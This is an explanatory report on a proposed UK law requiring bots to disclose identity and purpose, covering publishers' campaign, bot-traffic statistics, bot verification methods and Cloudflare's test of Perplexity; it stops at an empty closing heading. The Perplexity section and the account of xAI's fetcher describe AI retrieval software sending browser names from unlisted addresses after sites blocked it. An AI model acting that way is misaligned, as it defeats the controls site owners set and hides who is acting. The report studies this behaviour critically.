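# The Guardian, The Sun and the proposed UK law against deceptive AI bots

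## What the newspapers asked for in October 2026

In October 2026 the heads of eight UK national newspapers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a proposed law on bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Anyone running a bot on UK websites would have to say who they are, how to contact them and what they want the content for. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP and former minister, presented the proposal to the House of Commons in June 2026 as the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, or the Hinds bill for short. He is working on it with the News Media Association, the trade body for UK news publishers.

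The trade publication Press Gazette reported the letter on 16 October, the day the bill was due its second reading, which is the first Commons debate on a bill's principles. As Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, these eight people signed for the national newspapers:

- Anna Bateson, chief executive, Guardian Media Group
- Chris Evans, editor, The Daily Telegraph
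- Chris Longcroft, executive vice-president and publisher, The Times and The Sunday Times
- Danny Groom, chief executive, Daily Mail
- Dominic Carter, executive vice-president and publisher, The Sun
- Geoff Maynard, editor in chief, Daily Express and Sunday Express
- Jon Slade, chief executive, Financial Times
- Neil McIntosh, editor, Daily Record

Of the eight newspaper signatories, five run the business side of a paper and three run a newsroom. They represent fewer than eight companies, since News UK publishes both The Times and The Sun, and Reach publishes the Express titles and the Daily Record. Technology executives also signed the letter.

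The bill would outlaw bots that hide their identity or purpose, but it would not forbid bots to copy articles, so the word "ban" in Press Gazette's headline could mislead. Nor did the papers bar any bot from their sites by signing. An AI company could send a bot to every page of a newspaper's website and still comply fully with the disclosure rule if it gave the bot's true name and purpose. Hinds said in June that the bill "doesn't seek to regulate AI models or dictate behaviour", as quoted in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026). The bill would also cover a register of operators, according to the long title on UK Parliament's page for the *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026).

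Hinds has described the problem in stronger terms than the remedy. In PoliticsHome's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), he asked readers to imagine unmarked vans pulling up at a warehouse, with drivers who break in, clear the shelves and sell the goods around the world. The bill would make bots identify themselves. Whether they may take a website's content would still depend on the site's technical defences and, for articles, on copyright law.

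### One article, three bots

When a reader opens a newspaper article on a phone, the browser sends a request to the newspaper's server, which sends back the page. A bot requests pages in the same way, but with no reader involved. Requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making the request. A browser's string contains its name and version, while an honest bot's contains the bot's own name and often the address of a page about its operator.

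Three bots request the article that morning. The first is a search engine's crawler, a bot that collects the contents of many pages, usually by following links. The search engine adds the article to its index so that it can list and link to it when somebody searches for news of the pool. This is called search indexing, and the paper usually welcomes it because some of those people click through.

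The second bot is also a crawler, but an AI company runs it. The company adds the article to a huge collection of text, which it uses to build, or train, an AI model. Nobody visits the paper as a result. The third bot fetches only this page, because somebody has just asked a chatbot whether the pool is closing and the chatbot needs a current source for its answer. This is called live retrieval. The person may get everything they wanted from the answer and never open the article.

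All three visitors to the swimming pool article copied content from the site automatically. This is scraping, although publishers mostly use the word for copying they did not agree to. Lawmakers have also tended to use broad definitions. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, notes that a bill before the US Congress defines a bot as any software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website, so all three would count as bots.

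The newspaper might want to admit the search engine, refuse the training crawler and charge for live retrieval. Its simplest tool is robots.txt, a file that lists bots by name and says which pages each may visit, but bots can ignore it. The paper can also set its server to reject requests that carry a particular user-agent string. This blocks a bot only if the string identifies it accurately, and the bot's operator writes the string.

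The AI company, or a contractor collecting text on its behalf, can replace the crawler's name with that of an ordinary phone browser, so that the request looks like a reader's. It can also use the name of the search engine's crawler, which the paper wants to let in. Tobitt reported in June that scrapers use both disguises, and gave a false Google label as the example. A deceptive bot is one that hides or misstates who runs it or what it is for.

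A newspaper that knows who operates a crawler may still not know whether to block it. One company may run a search engine and also build AI models, and if its crawler gives only the company's name, the paper cannot tell which of the two will use the article. If the paper blocks the crawler, it may lose readers from search; if it lets the crawler in, it may be supplying training text without payment. This is why the Hinds bill would require operators to state a purpose as well as an identity.

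### The argument put to Burnham

The signatories began with the harm they saw, writing that unidentifiable bots are "taking valuable content, imposing costs on businesses and weakening the market for ...". Each of these three factual claims needs its own evidence.

The first is the hardest to count. A well-disguised bot looks like a human visitor in a publisher's records, so the most successful deceptive bots are the least likely to appear in any statistic. Publishers could also overcount deceptive bots. The News Media Association's statement in InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* combines "unwanted or unverifiable" bot traffic in a single figure. A bot whose owner cannot be verified has not necessarily lied, and an unwanted bot may have identified itself openly. To support the letter's claim, a publisher would have to show that bots concealed their identity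 while copying articles.

A website's owner pays for the computing power and bandwidth used to answer every request, whether it comes from a person or a bot. The association added that heavy bot traffic can slow a site or crash it, much as a cyber attack would. Publishers could check the added cost against their own hosting bills, but the association gave no figure in its statement.

The reasoning behind the claim about the market is that an AI company has less reason to buy a licence from a newspaper if it can buy copied articles from a broker or scrape them unseen. The association estimated the "black market" in copied web content at over $1 billion worldwide. Tobitt gave a similar figure in June and traced it to Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media consultant, who was citing data from a company called Mordor. Both figures probably come from the same estimate. It covers scrapers and brokers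 in general, so it is little help in judging how much newspapers in particular have lost, and even less in judging what AI companies would have paid them if the brokers hadn't existed.

Publishers also complain about losing readers, a problem the bill would do less to address. The association blamed significant falls in traffic to news sites on chatbots that fetch articles in real time. The Media Leader's *Sky, BBC and ITN call on Starmer to ‘stamp out’ Big Tech’s* likewise reported that AI search products make people less likely to click through to a publisher's site. But a live-retrieval bot that identifies itself honestly can reduce a newspaper's traffic just as much as a disguised one. Disclosure would help only if the newspaper then blocked the bot or charged it for access.

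The second half of the argument, as Tobitt set it out in October, is that website owners would see who was taking their content and could turn away those who would not pay, which would give AI companies an incentive to strike fair deals. Each of these steps is a prediction that rests on an assumption, and nobody can check them against the record in Britain because no such law exists there.

Disclosure would make refusal possible only if operators who hide today started telling the truth. The News Media Association accepts that some responsible operators already identify their bots and state a purpose, so a new duty would change little for them. It would matter most for the operators with the strongest reasons to evade it, who could lie on an official form as easily as in a user-agent string. Whether they complied would depend on the penalty and the chance of detection.

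A newspaper that refuses access will get a deal only if the AI company wants its articles enough to pay and has no easy substitute. The second condition is hard to meet, because a chatbot asked about the swimming pool can answer from the council's website or from a rival paper that let the bot in. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation or a large archive would be in a stronger position to negotiate. In the Alton Herald's *MP launches bid to protect local journalism from AI bots*, Hinds conceded that the bill "would not solve every challenge facing local journalism" and said publishers should be able to decide whether to block access, allow it or agree a price.

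The signatories also said that trusted information, including professional journalism, is critical to the country's democracy and to its "epistemic security", roughly its ability to tell what is true. This judgement about the value of journalism explains why they took a commercial grievance to the prime minister, but it does not show that a disclosure law would bring newspapers any money.

### Why papers with opposed politics signed together

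The Guardian is on the left of British politics, and The Daily Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Daily Express are on the right. The papers also have different sources of income. The Financial Times and The Times rely largely on subscriptions, The Guardian asks its readers for contributions, and the popular titles depend more on advertising. The effect of scraping on a newspaper does not depend on its editorial line. A copied article can lose one paper a subscription and another advertising revenue. The Media Leader reported that AI search had done the most harm to publishers dependent on automated advertising sales, which gives the tabloids at least as much reason to sign as the broadsheets.

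Rivals also have a reason to want the same rule for everybody. If only The Guardian could identify and refuse an AI company's bot, the company could still read about the same event in The Sun. The papers can support a disclosure rule without agreeing on a price, or on whether to sell at all, so a paper that wants AI companies as customers can back the bill alongside one that wants to keep them out.

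The newspapers have campaigned together before, over demands that were harder to agree on. In February 2025, national and regional papers launched "Make It Fair", a campaign against plans by the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, to loosen copyright law for AI companies. Many of the biggest papers gave it a wraparound front page, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Newspapers issue joint AI ‘content theft’ plea to Starmer*.

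A year later, a smaller group formed with a more commercial aim. The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism* (2026) described five news organisations' plans for shared standards and licensing frameworks for access to their work. City AM's *UK media giants join forces to curb AI’s use of their journalism* named the group as the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition and the five as the BBC, Sky News, the Financial Times, The Guardian and The Daily Telegraph. The Sun, The Times, the Daily Mail, the Express titles and the Daily Record were not among the founders, but all of them signed in October, when the request was only that bots identify themselves.

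### The government's response

Neither Burnham nor the department responsible appears to have replied in public by early December 2026. The department responsible has also changed. In June, the legal news service Out-Law asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether the government backed the bill (*New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*). By 8 September, *Online Safety* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, listed Lisa Nandy as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A bill about websites and newspapers would now most naturally fall to her.

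The answer matters because the Hinds bill is a private member's bill, one proposed by an MP who is not a minister, and such bills seldom become law without government support. The law firm Wiggin said the same of this one. Tobitt mentioned that Burnham could instead introduce a similar bill of his own.

The newspapers have had no reply, which is at least better for them than the refusal another group got. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

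The newspapers had complained to Burnham that debate about AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" while bots were already doing harm. He has since focused more on those existential risks. On 30 November the MP Liam Byrne questioned him about AI systems advancing faster than anyone can make them safe. According to Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister quoted a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute told him that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. By the end of November it was doubtful that the risks were still "distant", though the newspapers' case against deceptive bots does not depend on their being so. On 4 December PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing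 Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported Burnham's warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it.

At the end of October, the News Media Association wrote to ministers with a second request, urging them to support the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, over new commercial terms from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Publishers objected to a clause on scraping in those terms. By 2 November the association had welcomed an investigation by the regulator, according to the news list in InPublishing's *Industry regulation*.

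## How much news website traffic comes from bots

About a fifth of the traffic to the websites of News UK, publisher of The Times and The Sun, came from bots in the six months to September 2026. *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months* (Tobitt, 2026) reported the figure from a conference on 10 September, where Tom Jackson, the company's chief technology officer, also said News UK was blocking 6% of all its traffic as malicious bots.

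"Traffic" can mean visits or individual requests. If Jackson meant visits, about 80 of every 100 came from people and 20 from bots. News UK blocked 6 of those 20 and let in the other 14.

The company first used a block list, which turns away known AI bots and admits everything else, and later moved to an allow list, which admits only the bots it has approved. When People Inc., a US magazine publisher, made the same change, the number of user-agent strings it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to over 30,000, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*.

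If News UK's allow list worked as intended, most of the 14 were bots the company had approved. They could include search engine bots, as well as those of Meta and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which both have licensing deals with News UK's parent company. Some may still have been unapproved, because an unapproved bot doesn't necessarily look malicious. Jackson called the allow list "not really nuanced and sophisticated enough".

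Some of the 6 blocked visits may not have been attempts to copy articles for AI. Publishers use the same software against several kinds of attack. Tobin (2026) reported in *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots* that the French daily also uses it to stop bots that try stolen passwords on readers' accounts.

News UK blocks bots with software from a company called Netacea, according to *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In a case study of a large, unnamed UK news publisher, Netacea (2025) said its software reads the log of requests to a site and uses machine learning to judge the intent behind each one. The software classed 24% of that publisher's traffic as malicious, including bots that kept changing their IP addresses and bots that sent false user-agent strings to look like people.

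Software of this kind sometimes mistakes bots for readers and readers for bots. A visit from a bot that behaves enough like a reader is counted among the 80 in every 100 classed as human. If one in ten of those 80 visits came from such a bot, the true bot share at News UK would be 28%. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that a University of Bamberg study found detection systems wrongly put partial blocks on 7% to 15% of real traffic.

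The 20% figure comes from a well-defended publisher. Jackson said the share was "significantly higher" when News UK first installed the software and fell as its sites became "less of a target". A local paper without such software may well get a higher share of its traffic from bots, and would find it harder to count them.

### Where the campaign's figures come from

The campaign for the Hinds bill has used much larger numbers. In June the News Media Association said that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time and that 99% of bot traffic was "unwanted or unverifiable". It also said that AI bot traffic rose by 300% in 2025, and that traffic from AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for users, rose by almost 8,000%. The association gave no sources for these figures in the version of its statement that InPublishing published.

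Most of the figures match ones technology companies had already published. The 99% is in Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), and the rise of almost 8,000% is in HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The 300% probably comes from Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025). The claim that bots had overtaken people fits a figure from Cloudflare. Chowdhury's *terms.txt* (2026) compares that figure with other counts.

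| Campaign figure | Source | What the source counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots have overtaken people | Cloudflare, in Chowdhury | Requests for web pages on its network, 57.5% of them from bots | June 2026 |
| 49% of traffic from bots, 99% of it unwanted or unverifiable | Fastly | All requests to websites and apps that use its security products | January 2026 |
| AI bot traffic up 300% | Akamai (probably) | Requests from bots that it classes as AI | About a year to November 2025 |
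| Agent traffic up almost 8,000% | HUMAN Security | Traffic from AI agents and AI-driven browsers to its customers | 2025 against 2024 |
| Scraping trade worth $1 billion | Mordor, in Tobitt | Scrapers and brokers of copied content | Not given |

Cloudflare, Fastly, Akamai and HUMAN Security all sell services that detect or block bots. Fastly also lists TollBit as a partner, and TollBit charges for bot access to publishers' pages. Each company decides what to count, and alarming totals help sell its services, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

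Cloudflare's data put bots at 57.5% of page requests in June but at only 35.2% of all web requests, the figure in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The gap is probably due to browsers requesting many photographs, scripts and adverts along with each article, while a crawler may request only the page. The page figure is more useful to a newspaper worried about copied articles.

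The phrase "for the first time" is also open to dispute. Chowdhury noted that Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. Imperva counts all requests, including those between programs, so the difference between its figures and Cloudflare's doesn't show a trend.

### What "unwanted or unverifiable" means

Fastly's products inspect around 6.5 trillion requests a month, but the sample includes only the company's own customers. Fastly keeps a list of bots it considers useful to websites, such as search engine crawlers and tools that check whether a site is working. Requests from these "wanted" bots made up 1% of the total in January 2026. Fastly counted all other automated requests, 48% of the total, as "unwanted".

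*Nearly Half the Web Isn't Human*, a post by King and Griffeth on Fastly's blog, includes the words "or unverifiable". The unwanted group contains impostors and password thieves, but also "generic automation". It would probably include a student's short program that checks a page once a day for changes, even if the program deceived nobody. Fastly's totals do not separate bots that gave a false name from bots that gave none, so the 99% figure does not measure how common deception is.

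The 99% figure is also wrong for newspapers. In the same report, Fastly found that publishers had 14% more human traffic, 22% less unwanted bot traffic and 587% more wanted bot traffic than the average for all industries. Applying those differences to the averages gives a bot share of about 42% for publishers' traffic, with unwanted bots making up roughly 85% to 90% of the bot traffic. The 42% share is still high, at about twice what Jackson reported for News UK.

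Fastly's figures have also varied considerably. In early 2025, Fastly put bots at 37% of traffic and classed 89% of them as unwanted (*Commerce Industry Attacks Double*, 2025). In December 2025, it put bots at 29%, with about 25% of all traffic unwanted. The 49% figure came in its next report. A 20-point jump between consecutive reports is hard to attribute to a rise in bot traffic alone, and changes in Fastly's customers or methods may explain part of it.

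Bots that Fastly could identify as belonging to AI companies made up 8% of the wanted bots, or less than one request in 1,000 overall. An AI company's disguised bot would be in the unwanted 48% or, if the disguise was good enough, in the 51% that Fastly counted as human.

### Large rises from small beginnings

Akamai reported that AI bot traffic on its platform quadrupled in a year (a 300% rise) but still made up nearly 1% of all bot traffic there. If other bot traffic stayed level, the share a year earlier was roughly a quarter of 1%. The six busiest AI bots in Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) all have well-known names, among them OpenAI's GPTBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. The growth was therefore largely in bots that Akamai could recognise, and it is weak evidence for a surge in disguised ones.

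The figure for agents has the same problem, but to a greater degree. HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise in agent traffic, nearly eightyfold, but warned that the 2024 volumes were very low. By December 2025 agents still produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, and 77% of their activity was on product and search pages, so they were not mainly reading the news.

HUMAN Security had figures more relevant to newspapers, which the campaign did not use. Traffic from what it calls AI scrapers, mostly bots doing live retrieval, grew by 597% between January and December 2025. Media sites received 40.9% of that traffic, more than any other industry.

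TollBit collects data from sites that use its service, many of them publishers. TollBit recorded one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 by the end of the year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. At the later rate, the 80 human visits in the News UK example would come with two or three visits from AI bots that TollBit could recognise. The rest of the 20 bot visits would come from other kinds of bot.

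The $1 billion estimate has the weakest support. The News Media Association called the trade a "black market", but scraping companies also do lawful work, such as collecting shop prices for comparison sites. The estimate has no year, list of companies or rule for what counts as illicit, so it shows at most that people pay for scraped data.

### Measurements from researchers with nothing to sell

Independent researchers have measured much smaller samples, but they describe more clearly what they counted. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested live retrieval between September and November 2026. The researchers set up their own websites, asked AI services questions about the pages and recorded every request that arrived.

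Software from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, identified itself by name and typically sent one request per question. Software from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent the user-agent string of an ordinary browser and typically made six requests. If somebody gave xAI's model the address of the swimming pool article and asked whether the pool was closing, a newspaper that relied on user-agent strings could record six page views by readers even though no reader had visited the page.

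This is direct evidence that a large AI company's traffic can look human in a newspaper's records. It does not show how much of a newspaper's traffic is AI traffic that looks human, because the researchers asked all the questions themselves.

Another way to look for deception is to check whether bots that use a well-known crawler's name are really that crawler. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared the names in server logs with the networks the requests came from. If at least 90% of the requests under a bot's name came from one network, it treated the few from unusual networks as possible fakes. These made up 33 of 9,103 requests (about 0.4%) in the name of Google's crawler and 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) in the name of the crawler for Baidu, the Chinese search engine.

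So bots rarely posed as search engines on those sites. But the method cannot detect bots that pose as a person's browser, which seems to be more common. Thales found that bots most often pretended to be Chrome, Google's browser, as reported in *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026).

The share of traffic from bots can be far higher at a small site than any of the industry averages. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined 20 days of logs from the Community Science Institute, which tests water quality around Ithaca, New York, and estimated that AI bots and crawlers produced 80% to 95% of the traffic. It inferred this because requests for local water data came from all over the world, and at regular intervals that no person would keep up.

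### What bots cost a website

The institute in Ithaca gives its data away, so copying did it no commercial harm, but the bots slowed its server for human visitors. Bots that identified themselves would have slowed it just as much, although the institute could have blocked them more easily.

Bots can also cost websites more per request than readers do. Websites keep copies of popular pages in a cache, a set of servers close to readers, and serve everything else from a main server, which costs more. Readers mostly want today's news, while a crawler may request decades of old articles. In Fastly's January data, bots made 47% of the requests that a cache could answer and 60% of those that went to the main server. Chen and colleagues cite a similar complaint from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that AI crawlers disproportionately request rarely read pages missing from its caches.

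A British news publisher's use of Amazon's cloud computing fell by 24% after Netacea began blocking malicious bots, according to Netacea's case study. Netacea also advertised "potential savings" of £15 million a year, but it did not show how it had calculated them, and the case study ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The fall in cloud use is more credible because a publisher can read it off an invoice. Tobitt reported that the official justification for a similar bill in New York put publishers' spending on bandwidth and security in the "millions of dollars", also without showing a calculation.

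The News Media Association gave no example of a newspaper that bots had forced offline, but Chen and colleagues found behaviour that would put more strain on an overloaded server. When their server reported a temporary fault, OpenAI's software, which identified itself by name throughout, sent three to eight requests in all. xAI's sent five to seven, some at the same time, and Anthropic's stopped after one. A server can also tell visiting software how long to wait before trying again, but none of the services followed that instruction.

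Most publishers worry more about losing visits, and openly declared bots cause much of that loss too. Cloudflare compares the number of pages a company's crawlers request with the number of visitors the company sends back. In mid-2026, Chowdhury reported, Google's crawlers requested about five pages for each visitor it sent back, and OpenAI's requested several hundred. These ratios somewhat overstate the imbalance, because visits from phone apps often arrive without a record of where they came from. Cloudflare can calculate the ratios only for crawlers whose operators it knows.

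Google's AI summaries also seem to keep readers away from news websites, though Google does not hide its crawler. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of searches that did not. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since they may appear mostly for questions that are easy to answer. Jackson, at News UK, said AI had not caused a "cliff edge" fall in traffic.

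Disguised bots do additional harm because a newspaper cannot block or charge a bot it mistakes for a reader or for Google's crawler. Le Monde's technology chief told Tobin that posing as Google is one of the first things intruders try. Disguised bots also distort the audience figures a paper uses to sell advertising. None of the traffic statistics measures the cost of these harms.

A publisher that can identify AI bots may still lose readers by blocking them. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers' traffic before and after they blocked AI crawlers and found a fall of about 7% within six weeks. The loss of bot visits alone could have explained this fall, so the paper repeated the analysis with records from a panel of human internet users and found a drop of similar size.

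## How a disguised crawler was caught: Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI company whose chatbot answers questions using web pages, of disguising its bot on websites that had refused it. Cloudflare runs a network that handles requests to websites before passing them on. It based the accusation on an experiment with new websites that only its staff knew about. Perplexity replied the next day that Cloudflare had misunderstood its product and had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic.

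### Checking a bot's name and address

The weakest way to identify a visitor is to read the user-agent string, which shows only the name the operator chose to send. An operator whose bot gives a browser's name may not mean to deceive anybody. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a bot may run on the same software as a browser and give the browser's name so that pages display properly. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and they are drafting a technical standard for identifying bots.

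A better check uses the IP address, the number the server sends the page to. A bot can give a false name and still get the page, but if it gave a false address, the page would go somewhere else. Many operators publish the addresses their bots use so that websites can compare them with the address on a request.

Google publishes such lists and also describes a manual check that uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Suppose the newspaper with the swimming pool article gets a request labelled as coming from Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and sent from 203.0.113.50, an address reserved for examples.

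1. The paper looks up the name registered for that address. For Googlebot, the name should end in googlebot.com. Here it belongs to a company that rents out servers, so the request fails the check.
2. If the name had ended in googlebot.com, the paper would look up which address belongs to that name. This second step matters because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, but only Google controls the directory entries for googlebot.com.
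3. The paper compares the two addresses. For 66.249.66.1, one of Google's own examples, the first lookup gives a googlebot.com name and the second leads back to 66.249.66.1, so a request from there passes.

The paper can now block the request from 203.0.113.50 with little risk to its place in Google's search results, but it still doesn't know who sent the request. The check is also useless against a bot that identifies itself as a browser, because nobody publishes a list of readers' addresses.

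Passing an address check does not always show who sent a request. Google rents computing power to other companies, and one of its published lists covers requests that websites on its cloud service send for their own users. Those requests come from Google's addresses, but Google did not decide to send them. Meunier and Major describe the same problem at cloud companies generally. The cloud company and the bot's operator may both list an address, and little links it to the operator. Operators can avoid this by buying their own addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

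### Checking a signature

Web Bot Auth, the proposal that Meunier and Major are drafting, would let a website check a bot's identity without relying on its address. The bot's operator creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at its own web address.

Each time the bot requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the website's name, the public key's web address, and the times the signature was made and will expire. The bot sends all this with the request. The newspaper's server fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it. Software that only copied the bot's name would fail this check because it could not compute a valid signature without the private key.

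A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that web address signed the request. If the address belongs to OpenAI, the newspaper has good evidence that the bot does too. But Meunier and Major warn that a signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether its operator means well. An unknown company could register a web address, sign every request correctly, and switch to another address once websites began to block it. Web Bot Auth therefore protects well-known bots from impostors and lets a website recognise a bot it has dealt with before, but it does not reveal who runs an unfamiliar one.

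Signatures can also leak, and if one covers only the website's name, anyone who sees it can reuse it for other pages on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that operators make them cover the specific page as well.

The proposal would not cover the statement of purpose that the Hinds bill would require. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject, but the group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, rules out defining a vocabulary for bots' purposes. An operator could add a signed statement of its purpose, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, and the operator could still use the article for something else.

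### The experiment

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages. They had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, first confirmed that the blocks were stopping those two crawlers on the pages in question.

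The Cloudflare team then bought several new domain names and built websites on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and the team had not made them discoverable to outsiders, so Perplexity could not have found the text in a search index or in the training data of an older AI model. The team used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out of every page, and also blocked Perplexity's two declared bots.

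When the team asked Perplexity about these websites, it gave detailed answers about their content. The team found in the request logs that Perplexity had used its declared bot and, when that was blocked, software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. The second set of requests came from changing IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list. Perplexity's software ignored robots.txt or sometimes did not fetch it.

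When the team blocked the disguised requests, Perplexity still answered, using other sources, but its answers were less specific and lacked details from the test pages. This is good evidence that the earlier details had come from the disguised requests.

Cloudflare used machine learning and signals from its network to profile the disguised traffic and estimate its scale. It saw 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared bot and 3 to 6 million that it attributed to the disguised one, across tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, Perplexity disguised between 11% and 23% of its requests.

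The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's bot, ChatGPT-User, fetched robots.txt and stopped when it found that the file disallowed it. The team then removed that rule and served the bot a block page instead, and it stopped again. The team did not see another bot try to get the page in either case. An AI company could evidently run a similar service and respect refusals, though it would sometimes have less to tell its users.

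Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and updated the rules that its customers, including non-paying ones, can use to block AI crawlers so that they cover the disguised traffic. It said its software had already recognised all the disguised requests it observed as coming from a bot, though it could not count any that the software had mistaken for human visits. A newspaper that checked only crawlers' names and IP addresses would have missed the disguised requests, but Cloudflare could detect them by studying behaviour across a large network.

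### Perplexity's reply

In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had confused a crawler with a user's agent. A crawler collects pages whether or not anybody has asked about them, while an agent, in Perplexity's sense, fetches pages only when a user asks a question. Perplexity said it used those pages immediately to answer the question, and neither stored them nor trained AI models on them.

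On this view, asking Perplexity whether the swimming pool is closing is much the same as asking a human assistant to look it up. As Fast Company Middle East summarised the principle, a website that would show its content to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

Perplexity could cite Google's practice in its defence. Google's crawlers for products such as search always obey robots.txt on automatic visits, but its "user-triggered fetchers" ignore the file because a user asked for the page. The point was already in dispute a year earlier. In *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, Kozak (2024), who had previously led Google's global copyright policy, suggested that the maintainers of the robots.txt standard should clarify what counts as a crawler, or that agents might need separate rules.

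AI companies still disagree about whether their bots should follow robots.txt. In March 2026, Google introduced Google-Agent, a bot for AI agents that run on Google's own computers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, it does not follow robots.txt, whereas ChatGPT-User does. A newspaper that wants to keep Google-Agent out has to use a barrier that would also stop a human visitor, such as a login.

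Perplexity also warned that people researching an illness or comparing news from several papers would lose information if a network company classed their assistant as malicious. It said this would create a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depended on whether such companies had approved their tools. This is a serious objection to blocking every automated visitor, since some people will come to rely on assistants as others rely on browsers.

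Perplexity's other defence was that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for its customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, making fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If that is correct, Perplexity made no more than 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare called disguised, and these made up about 0.2% of Perplexity's own requests. Perplexity also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method, published an inaccurate diagram of how Perplexity's service worked and declined to answer questions.

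### How far the evidence goes

Perplexity may have a good objection to Cloudflare's count if the requests came from BrowserBase, but this doesn't explain away the experiment. Cloudflare asked Perplexity about websites that outsiders had no way of finding, and Perplexity's answers contained what was on them, so somebody had fetched the pages for Perplexity. If BrowserBase fetched them, it was working as Perplexity's contractor, and a newspaper in the same position would still have lost control of its article.

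The count is much less certain. The two companies' figures for the disguised traffic differ by a factor of at least 65. Cloudflare did not explain its profile in enough detail to show whether it matched only Perplexity or all of BrowserBase's customers. Perplexity published no records to support its lower figure. It would be unwise to rely on Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million as a measure of Perplexity's behaviour.

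Perplexity also has a reasonable objection to the word "crawler". The Cloudflare team tested live retrieval by asking questions as users. The experiment produced no evidence that Perplexity was secretly collecting pages to train a model or build an index. If robots.txt applies only to crawlers, as Perplexity in effect maintained, ignoring the file to answer a question did not break the standard.

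But the websites had blocked Perplexity-User by name as well as using robots.txt. A company that believes a user's agent has a right to the page can say so and keep using the agent's name, instead of sending a second request under a browser's name. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* observed that Perplexity had reframed the central accusation without disputing it.

BrowserBase runs browsers, so a user-agent string that names one could accurately describe the software rather than disguise it. The website would still have had no way of knowing that Perplexity was behind the request, which arrived after the site had turned Perplexity away. Whatever anyone intended, that is close to the conduct the Hinds bill is meant to stop.

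Cloudflare has an interest in the issue because it sells bot blocking. A month before the post, it launched a campaign to give publishers more control over AI companies' access. The team did not report how many websites it built or how many questions it asked, so readers cannot tell whether the disguised requests followed every refusal or only some. The basic design is easy to repeat, though, and Chen and colleagues used a similar one to test xAI's software.

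Cloudflare's test works because Perplexity's answers reveal what it has read. A company that copies articles for training produces no answer at the time, so a newspaper that planted a unique page could see an unfamiliar visitor take it but might never learn who the visitor was. Brokers who sell copied text to AI companies would be even harder to trace. A regulator could therefore use tests like Cloudflare's to catch disguised live-retrieval bots, but would probably need something else, such as the power to inspect companies' records, to catch disguised training crawlers.

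The result is also more than a year old. Cloudflare expected the behaviour to change as soon as it published its findings, so the experiment is evidence only about how Perplexity's software worked in the summer of 2025.

### When the agent runs on the reader's own computer

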